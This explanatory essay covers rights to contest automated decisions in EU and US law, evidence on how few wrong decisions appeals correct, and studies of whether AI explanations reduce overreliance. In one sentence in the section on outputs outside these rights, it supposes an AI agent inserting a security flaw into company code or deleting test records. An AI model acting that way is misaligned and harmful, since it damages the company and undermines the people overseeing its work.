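Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these rules apply equally when a human moderator made the first decision. A user can argue that her post did not break the rule, and the platform has to answer that argument. She does not have to explain how a classifier works.

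### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, this package would amend the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws to reduce compliance costs for business.

The Commission's draft would replace the right in Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. A contract could "require" an automated decision even if a human could have made it. People would still have the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Another change, which could matter a great deal to workers, would let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), an article on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, notes that Uber drivers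 have used access requests to defend their employment rights. The study concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

None of these GDPR changes was law by late 2026. The Council of the European Union announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament would follow.

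The changes to the AI Act went through faster. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for systems such as those that assess benefits or credit. The postponed duties include Article 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Commission did not propose to postpone, but it depends on the postponed rules about which systems count as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that no one can use Article 86 before December 2027.

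### Credit and secret scores in the United States

The United States has no general right to contest automated decisions, but its rules on credit are older than the GDPR and in some ways more demanding. A lender who refuses an application must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days, and either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must also be factors the lender actually considered, not plausible ones that played no part in the decision.

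These duties apply whether a person or a model refused her. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether hers was too short. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, a second law entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors, which the reporting agency must then investigate. Neither law requires the lender to have a person reconsider the refusal.

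When the decision-maker is part of the government, the constitution can require more. From 2011 the Houston school district used a statistical model called EVAAS to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. A private company owned the model and kept the code secret. When teachers sued, their expert got limited access and could not reproduce the scores.

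In 2017 a federal court held that the teachers could take their claim of unfair procedure to trial. A score might be wrong because of a typing mistake or a fault in the code, and a teacher had no way to find out. The district also said it would not correct errors once the scores were complete, because changing one teacher's score would mean recalculating everyone's. The court suggested that if an agency's secret algorithm makes a fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to stop the agency from using it for such decisions. It did not order the company to publish its code. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

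The teachers in the case had a claim because they worked for a public body and had a legally protected interest in their jobs. The case did not establish a general right to inspect algorithms. When a private employer's software rejects a job applicant, no public body is involved, and the applicant usually has no legally protected interest in the job.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

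The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies if an automated output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by providing a score or recommendation. The benefits model's recommendation qualifies even though a caseworker signs the decision. However, the bill's duties fall on any "person doing business in Colorado", a phrase that does not clearly describe a state agency.

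After an unfavourable decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can have wrong data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, a claimant could correct a misread payslip, but not a risk score based on it.

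She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. This is one of the most exact descriptions of human review in any of these laws, but the organisation only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer is entitled to understand the principal factors behind the output, but not to see source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

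Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), the law creates no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed. A statement issued with the draft rules of October 2026 said enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement was not binding, and asked for at least another twelve months. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules.

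California's rules start on the same day but apply much more narrowly. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only businesses above a certain size, and only significant decisions that a system makes without human involvement. A decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer can interpret the output, considers the other evidence and has the power to change the decision. Where the rules apply, the business generally has to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The rules do not cover public benefits.

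| Right | What triggers it | What the organisation must disclose | Human review | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | The person's data, and the procedure and principles applied to it | Yes, on request | No weights or code; a regulator or court can weigh trade secrets |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system | Nothing to the person affected | Staff oversee the system; no right to a review of one's own case | None to the person affected |
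| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | None |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | A platform restricts content or an account, or rejects a report | Reasons, and any use of automation | Yes, staff must supervise complaints | None |
| US credit notices | Refusal of credit or worse terms | Specific principal reasons; the credit report, if the lender used one | No; the reporting agency must investigate disputed data | None beyond the factors |
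| US due process (Houston) | A public body takes away a protected interest | Enough for a fair chance to challenge the decision | A fair hearing | Not necessarily; the body may have to stop using the score |
| Colorado, from 2027 | An output materially influences an unfavourable decision | The system's role and identity, and the types and sources of data | Yes, if commercially reasonable | The reviewer learns the principal factors, but not weights or code |

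### Does a right to contest require an explanation?

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban made the main case for adopting a right to contest AI decisions in the United States in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). American proposals at the time mostly concerned checks on whole systems, such as impact assessments before launch, and Kaminski and Urban wanted to add an individual right. They based it on due process theory, in which a hearing helps correct errors and respects the person the decision affects.

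They also argued that a right to contest can take very different forms. A law can spell out each step or state only a general standard, and it can cover only procedure or add substantive protections. American rules on disputed credit-card charges set deadlines and limit what the customer can lose. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets a person contest a decision but sets no deadline, standard of proof or grounds on which she should win. An organisation could therefore hear her objection and confirm its decision in a single sentence.

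European scholars argued about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi said it did not, because the only explicit mention is in Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. They also said that the required information about "the logic involved" could be a general description of the system, written before any decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information has to be meaningful to a person who wants to use their rights. Mostowy drew the same conclusion from the right to contest, since people can't dispute a decision effectively without knowing what it was based on. He thought counterfactuals and explanations that let people experiment with the inputs fit Article 22 best.

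The Dun & Bradstreet ruling largely settled the legal question in favour of explanation. The Court of Justice said that the main purpose of explaining a decision is to let people express their views and contest it. But Douglas argues that companies cannot supply a good explanation if the model is complex, because post-hoc methods only approximate what the model does. He concludes that fully automated decisions should be limited to models simple enough to interpret directly.

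This objection is strong against challenges that depend on how the model reasoned, but many challenges do not depend on that, including the one brought by the claimant whose payslip was misread.

Freiesleben, Meding and König's claim that European law may already provide the evidence for a reversal therefore looks strongest for wrong inputs. People's rights to get a copy of their data and have it corrected cover wrong inputs directly. The right to express a point of view gives a person a chance to present facts the model did not use. Their third kind of evidence, disagreement between equally good models, is harder to find in the law. The Court's ruling concerns the procedure an organisation applied, and a bank could argue that this excludes models it never used. The ruling also does not clearly oblige a bank to rerun its model on corrected data, although information about how different data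 would have changed the result comes close.

These rights also leave much of the practical detail to the organisations that must honour them. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, who sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions and then advised both a person flagged for welfare fraud and the agency that flagged her. The experts distinguished descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative explanations of why its result is justified. A descriptive explanation could be a perfect account of the fraud model and still give her no reason to accept the decision. The experts also distinguished courts from other channels, such as complaints to the agency. Courts could not handle a challenge to every automated decision, so most challenges will depend on procedures that agencies and companies design themselves. The experts added that neither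 explaining nor contesting decisions helps much if the policy behind the system is flawed. A claimant can show that the agency applied its fraud criteria wrongly to her, but an individual appeal is a poor way to challenge the criteria themselves.

### Outputs outside these rights

These laws give people almost no way to contest an ordinary chatbot answer. If a chatbot misstates a benefit's income limit and a claimant therefore decides not to apply, no office has made a decision she can challenge. The Colorado General Assembly explicitly excluded general-purpose chatbots, provided that nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. In the EU, false statements about a named person are a partial exception, because that person can ask the company to correct their personal data.

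Colorado's law also excludes tools that only summarise information for a human, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. An office could rely on this exclusion even if the tool's summary of a medical file left out the claimant's main diagnosis.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, often work entirely inside a company. If an agent inserts a security flaw into the company's code or deletes its test records, the company can discipline its staff, change the agent or sue a supplier. No outsider can appeal, because the agent has not decided anything about an identifiable person. That changes if the same agent ranks job applicants, because each applicant then receives a decision.

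Some people cannot know that an AI decision has harmed them. If a model shows a job advert mainly to men, the women who never see it receive no refusal and no notice of their rights, and Colorado's definition of a consequential decision leaves out advertising. Claimants with foreign surnames do receive letters, but no letter mentions the other claimants. Discrimination law can deal with both cases if somebody has figures for the whole group. The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed therefore treated collective challenges as separate from individual ones, and EU law allows certain organisations to bring complaints and lawsuits on behalf of many people. Such an organisation still has to learn of the pattern, and the rights described here give each person access only to her own file.

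## How many wrong decisions do appeals bring to light?

A right to appeal corrects a wrong decision only if the person affected suspects an error, challenges the decision and wins. Some cases drop out at each step, so the share of errors that appeals correct is a product of three shares:

share of errors corrected = share noticed × share of those contested × share of contested errors reversed

Here is an invented example. A benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 500 notice that something is wrong, 50 of the 500 appeal, and reviewers reverse 40 of the 50 refusals:

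0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04

Appeals correct 4% of the errors. If nobody appeals a correct refusal, the office can also truthfully report that 80% of appeals succeed. Even perfect reviewers would raise the share of errors corrected only to 5%. With the current reviewers, it would rise to 8% if another 50 of the people who noticed an error appealed.

How many people notice an error depends on what kind it is. The benefits claimant will probably notice a misread payslip if her letter states her income, but she is much less likely to spot a misapplied rule or the influence of an old appeal. People sometimes appeal without knowing what went wrong, and a reviewer who looks at the whole file afresh may then find the error.

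### Refusals of care by US health insurers

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the part of US public health insurance for older people that private insurers run. These insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which is called prior authorisation. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, reports that the insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those, at least partly. Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals, or some 380,000, and about 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. The 9% is not the share of errors corrected, because many of the refusals were presumably right.

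KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the latest reversal rate, for 2025, at 67%. This figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, so the drop from 80.7% may not be a real change. The insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. Reversals were less common in Medicaid plans (47%), which cover people on low incomes, and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason is that Medicare Advantage insurers must send every refusal they uphold to an independent reviewer, which gives them an incentive to consider appeals carefully.

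Rates can be much higher for a single service. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed their decision in 95% of the appeals.

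These cases are comparable to automated decisions, but most are not automated themselves. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report based on internal documents from the three largest insurers, describes several predictive tools, but the companies maintain that only human reviewers can issue a final refusal. When UnitedHealthcare tested one such tool in 2021, reviewers worked faster and refused more often. According to the company's minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviews had missed. Press reports have linked another algorithm, nH Predict, to refusals of care, but UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide admissions. The contractor behind nH Predict, naviHealth, handled half of the skilled nursing requests in the June 2024 data. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals,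 insurers reversed 97% of them, only slightly more than the 95% overall. None of these figures separates refusals that involved a predictive tool from the rest.

### Complaints about online moderation

Content moderation involves far more automation. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites European Commission figures showing that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems by February 2026. The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

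This total mixes automated and human decisions. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements of reasons that eight very large platforms issued under the Digital Services Act, to study how much moderation is automated. The 30% figure does not show whether software or staff made more of the mistakes that users got reversed, and it leaves out everyone who never complained.

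Far fewer disputes reach an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 10,000 complaints between November 2024 and August 2025, according to Courthouse News. Just over 3,300 were within its remit, and it issued more than 1,500 rulings in that time. In the year to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 complaints, and Courthouse News reports that independent reviewers frequently overturned the platforms' decisions.

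### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

People who appeal are more likely than others who were refused to have a strong case, a helpful doctor, or a missing document they can now supply, so they are not a random sample of those refused. Two offices could each refuse 1,000 people, with the first wrong about 50 of them and the second about 500. If 50 wrongly refused people appeal at each office, nobody else does, and 40 win, both offices will report that 80% of appeals succeed, although the first is wrong in 5% of its refusals and the second in 50%.

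Estimating the error rate requires checking a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this with 250 refusals of prior authorisation that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. After coding experts and, where necessary, doctors reviewed the files, the office estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. It had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that people appealed in 2014–2016. Using that figure as the error rate would have overestimated it almost sixfold. The two figures are from different years, and the 75% includes refusals to pay for care already given. They also measure slightly different things, because the experts judged the file as it stood, whereas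 a patient can win an appeal by adding to it.

Figures from the HHS Office of Inspector General also give a rough upper limit on the share of errors that appeals corrected. In 2018 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million prior authorisation requests and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal. If 13% of refusals were wrong that year too, there were about 195,000 errors. If every reversal corrected one of them, appeals corrected 44%. The real share was probably lower, since some appeals must have succeeded on new documents. So the invented 4% may be too low for American health insurance, but on these assumptions appeals left more than half of the wrong refusals uncorrected.

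### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The system spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. But her entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight. If she earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without work, the system averaged her income to 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the whole year, which made it look as though she had hidden income. She then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

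Many recipients knew that they had reported their income correctly, and by January 2017 they were telling their stories to newspapers and collecting them online. At first they contested the amounts of their own debts. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that an averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. Other members reached the same conclusion. But each ruling was binding only in its own case, and the tribunal did not publish them. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 and criticised how the department treated people, but did not settle whether the debts were lawful.

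Legal aid lawyers then looked for a test case. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left little reason for a ruling. Deanna Amato brought the next case. It ended in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, when the government conceded that her debt had no valid basis. By then the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about income averaging as early as 2014.

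People noticed this fault quickly, and many who kept contesting their debts won, without anyone having to inspect the software. The scheme continued because each successful challenge changed only one person's debt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents had more trouble winning. The tax office paid childcare benefits in advance and, if it found even a small mistake in the paperwork, could demand the whole year's money back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. These demands rested on a legal interpretation that officials applied by hand, and it was the harshest element of the system. Automation was only part of the cause. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk and selected some for staff to check, but fraud investigators separately stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency.

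Parents contested their own repayments, but most of them lost for years because the highest administrative court read the law as the tax office did until October 2019. The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed a pattern earlier because she represented many parents from one agency in Eindhoven, all of whom had lost their benefits in 2014. The national ombudsman took up their complaints and criticised the tax office in 2017. From 2018, journalists and two members of parliament obtained internal documents that showed the extent of the problem. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, more than six years after the Eindhoven parents lost their benefits.

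In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had unlawfully used applicants' nationality, including as an indicator in the risk model. Individual appeals had little chance of exposing this part of the scandal, because parents' letters did not disclose it and finding it required an authority with the power to examine the tax office's systems.

### Pooling complaints to find patterns

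A single complaint can expose a wider fault if the organisation looks for the cause. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes an insurer that refused to pay for a man's radiation therapy because its system had misread the dates of an approval. The provider disputed the refusal with a screenshot, and the insurer paid and corrected the system. At another insurer, software had matched a 108-dollar physical therapy claim to the wrong tax number. The insurer discovered the fault only when the inspectors asked for the file, and then found that it might have affected 163 other claims.

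If the organisation does not examine complaints together, someone else has to. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports are good for discovering harms, but that nobody can act on them until they are combined. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for combining them. As reports arrive, the method tests whether any subgroup is experiencing more harm than its share of the population would suggest. Checking repeatedly and for many subgroups would normally produce false alarms, so the test corrects for both. Using only a fraction of the original data on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, it found groups that researchers already knew to be worse affected.

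The method depends on who complains. Suppose that 20% of benefit claimants have foreign surnames and that the model wrongly refuses them 1.5 times as often as others. If everyone who is wrongly refused is equally likely to complain, people with foreign surnames will make up 27% of the complaints. A simple test would need about 200 complaints to have a good chance of telling 27% from 20%. But if they are only two-thirds as likely to complain as others who are wrongly refused, they will make up 20% of the complaints, and the pattern will disappear however many complaints come in. Dai and colleagues therefore set out the assumptions about reporting behaviour needed to infer a difference in harm.

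An audit that collects its own data avoids this problem. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations came to abandon algorithms, found large targeted audits highly effective. The auditors often struggled to get realistic inputs, and one solution was to gather data from affected people who consented.

Finding a pattern does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* reports that case studies from out-of-court disputes confirmed failures that organisations had already raised with the platforms. The studies went to the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. In the vast majority of the cases, the platforms did not carry out the rulings, so the content that broke the rules stayed online.

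### Are appeals worth the trouble?

There is a good case for appeals even if they correct only a minority of errors. A successful appeal fully corrects the decision for the person who made it, and tens of millions of platform users have had decisions corrected this way. Appeals also leave a record, and the lawyers in Australia and the Netherlands would have had little to build on without it. An organisation may also take more care over decisions it expects to have to defend.

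The evidence that appeals deter wrong refusals is weak, at least in American health insurance. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals in every year from 2019 to 2024. If losing appeals had taught insurers to avoid such refusals, that rate should have fallen. Insurers have little incentive to avoid them, because an insurer that loses an appeal generally pays for care it should have covered anyway, and it saves money on every wrong refusal that nobody challenges. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that in 2022 UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to be appealed, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. But a company that takes more care only with people likely to appeal will lose fewer appeals and still make the same mistakes about everyone else.

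Appealing is also hardest for people with the least time, money or health. Insurers refused nursing-home residents skilled nursing care 40% of the time in June 2024, compared with 11% for other patients. Medical reasons may explain some of that gap, which the HHS Office of Inspector General wants investigated, but few people are in a worse position than these residents to fight a refusal. Even organisations need staff and patience to contest decisions. *Rights without reach* (2025), by HateAid, a campaign group that supports victims of online abuse, draws on 301 reports of illegal content, 134 internal complaints and 50 out-of-court proceedings, which took the group 15 months.

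The organisation can take on some of this burden. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator of a system should have to show that a decision was fair, the opposite of what Robodebt required. Medicare Advantage's automatic independent review also helps, but only after the patient has made a first appeal. A benefits office could have someone re-examine a random sample of its refusals each month, which would also catch errors affecting people who never complain.

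## Do explanations help people notice when an AI is wrong?

People rarely challenge a decision that looks right to them, but an explanation might change that. If the benefits model gives its reasons, a caseworker could see that they are bad and reject the recommendation, and a claimant who reads them in her letter could object. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments. They typically give people advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and show some of the participants an explanation as well. Then they count how often people follow wrong advice (overreliance) and how often they reject correct advice (underreliance). A useful explanation would reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance. Many of the explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

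### When people and the AI are equally accurate

In the early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones 51% of the time. With the AI's help they were right 75% of the time, but they would have done better by leaving the task to the AI, which was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy, even if they ignore what the explanation contains.

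Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, people judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI got 84% right, and people working alone scored about the same. The third task used 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for an LSAT answer. After each question, participants learned whether they had been right.

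Seeing the AI's answer and confidence score helped people even without an explanation. On the beer reviews, people who saw them were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on any task. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and so learned to rely on it less.

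They also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less inclined to follow the AI in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that people trust the AI too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the LSAT data and found a different problem. They define a person's reliance as the probability that she adopts the AI's answer when it differs from her own:

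reliance = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own answer)

A person advised by an AI can lose accuracy by adopting too many or too few of its answers, or by adopting the wrong ones. Suppose she and the AI disagree on ten questions, and each is right on five. She would score ten if she adopted only the AI's five correct answers. If she adopts six of its answers, she can score at most nine. If she picks those six at random because she can't tell good advice from bad, she will score five on average. Of the five points she loses, one comes from adopting too many answers and four come from picking the wrong ones.

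Guo and colleagues found that Bansal's participants adopted the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from adopting answers on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce it. The loss is measured against a perfectly rational decision-maker, so no real person could recover all of it. Still, the finding suggests that participants needed help distinguishing the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and that telling them to trust it less would have done little good.

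### When checking is cheap

Some explanations do help people notice when an AI is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which people had to find the way out of a maze. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI, usually right about 80% of the time, named an exit. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

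In a study of 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance on the AI in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Following a highlighted path takes much less effort than solving a large maze, but not much less than solving a small one. When the explanation gave the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted more wrong answers than with highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong exit.

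Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice and not an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. In simplified form, they check if

chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake > effort of checking

As this account predicts, participants accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a check always catches the mistake, a check is worth an average of 10 cents for the 50-cent maze and 0.2 cents for the one-cent maze. In the last study, people also put a higher price on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes.

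The same reasoning suggests that people will check less as AI improves, because each check is less likely to find a mistake. If an AI were wrong only 2% of the time, checking its answer on the 50-cent maze would be worth one cent. People would then be less likely to be checking when the AI did make a mistake.

### Explanations that people can verify

The mazes were an unusually good case for explanations because every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong path. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with an individual decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. It compares the mazes to a class of mathematical problems that are very hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check.

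Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. In five of these, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and people and the AI together did better than either alone in only three. In those three, they also did so without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known.

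The same kind of explanation can help people check an AI's answer on one task but not on another. If an AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says Einstein was born in Ulm, a reader can confirm his birthplace from that sentence alone. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A bad explanation also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, since the AI may be right for the wrong reason. A person who notices the flaw in the explanation still has to work out the answer herself.

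No explanation lets anyone verify a forecast, such as whether a borrower will repay, but most benefits decisions are easier to check. If the model shows the line of the payslip from which it took the claimant's income, a caseworker can see within seconds that it misread 940 euros as 1,940. The misapplied rule on wage arrears is harder to catch. A fluent paragraph that cites the correct rule helps her about as little as the maze path written out in words, because to check it she has to read the rule and recalculate the income, which is most of the work of deciding the case.

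On this view, an explanation does not have to describe how the AI reached its answer. An AI could guess the exit of a maze and then draw a valid path to it, and the path would prove that the exit was correct. So verifying an explanation cannot reveal a reason the AI did not disclose. The claimant can confirm that her landlord's signature is missing, but she will not learn from that about the old note that tipped the model toward refusal.

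Fok and Weld also object to the usual way of measuring overreliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the AI, she is acting sensibly, even on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. An experiment that counts those occasions as overreliance is partly measuring bad luck. This is a fair defence of a caseworker who follows a very accurate model, but the claimant still receives a wrong decision when the model is wrong.

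### Making people think first

Designers can also leave the explanation as it is and change the procedure around it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly divides remedies for overreliance into those that push people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI and how reliable it is.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three *cognitive forcing* designs, which push people to think. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The forcing designs made people commit to an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a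 button if they wanted to see the suggestion.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without the AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

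Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with AI and forcing, 56% with AI but no forcing, and 42% without AI. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it presumably made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that making people commit to an answer first works better than the other two.

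Forcing has other drawbacks. People tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the design. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its substitute, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with forcing when the AI was wrong. A caseworker with forty files to finish may not welcome a screen that slows her down. She may also agree with the model for reasons unrelated to its explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that people may overrely on AI to avoid responsibility, and a caseworker who overrules the model may have to defend her decision.

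### Answers from language models

Language models usually justify their answers in fluent prose without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how this affected 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could also write a follow-up question they would like to ask.

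| Content of the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

People agreed with wrong answers at high rates partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what explanations were supposed to do. But when answers included both, most of that reduction disappeared.

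Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. The links in the experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, which is not always true of the sources that chatbots cite.

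Contradictions in the explanations helped people notice wrong answers more than having an explanation did. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. They would lose this clue if a model wrote more consistent explanations for its wrong answers.

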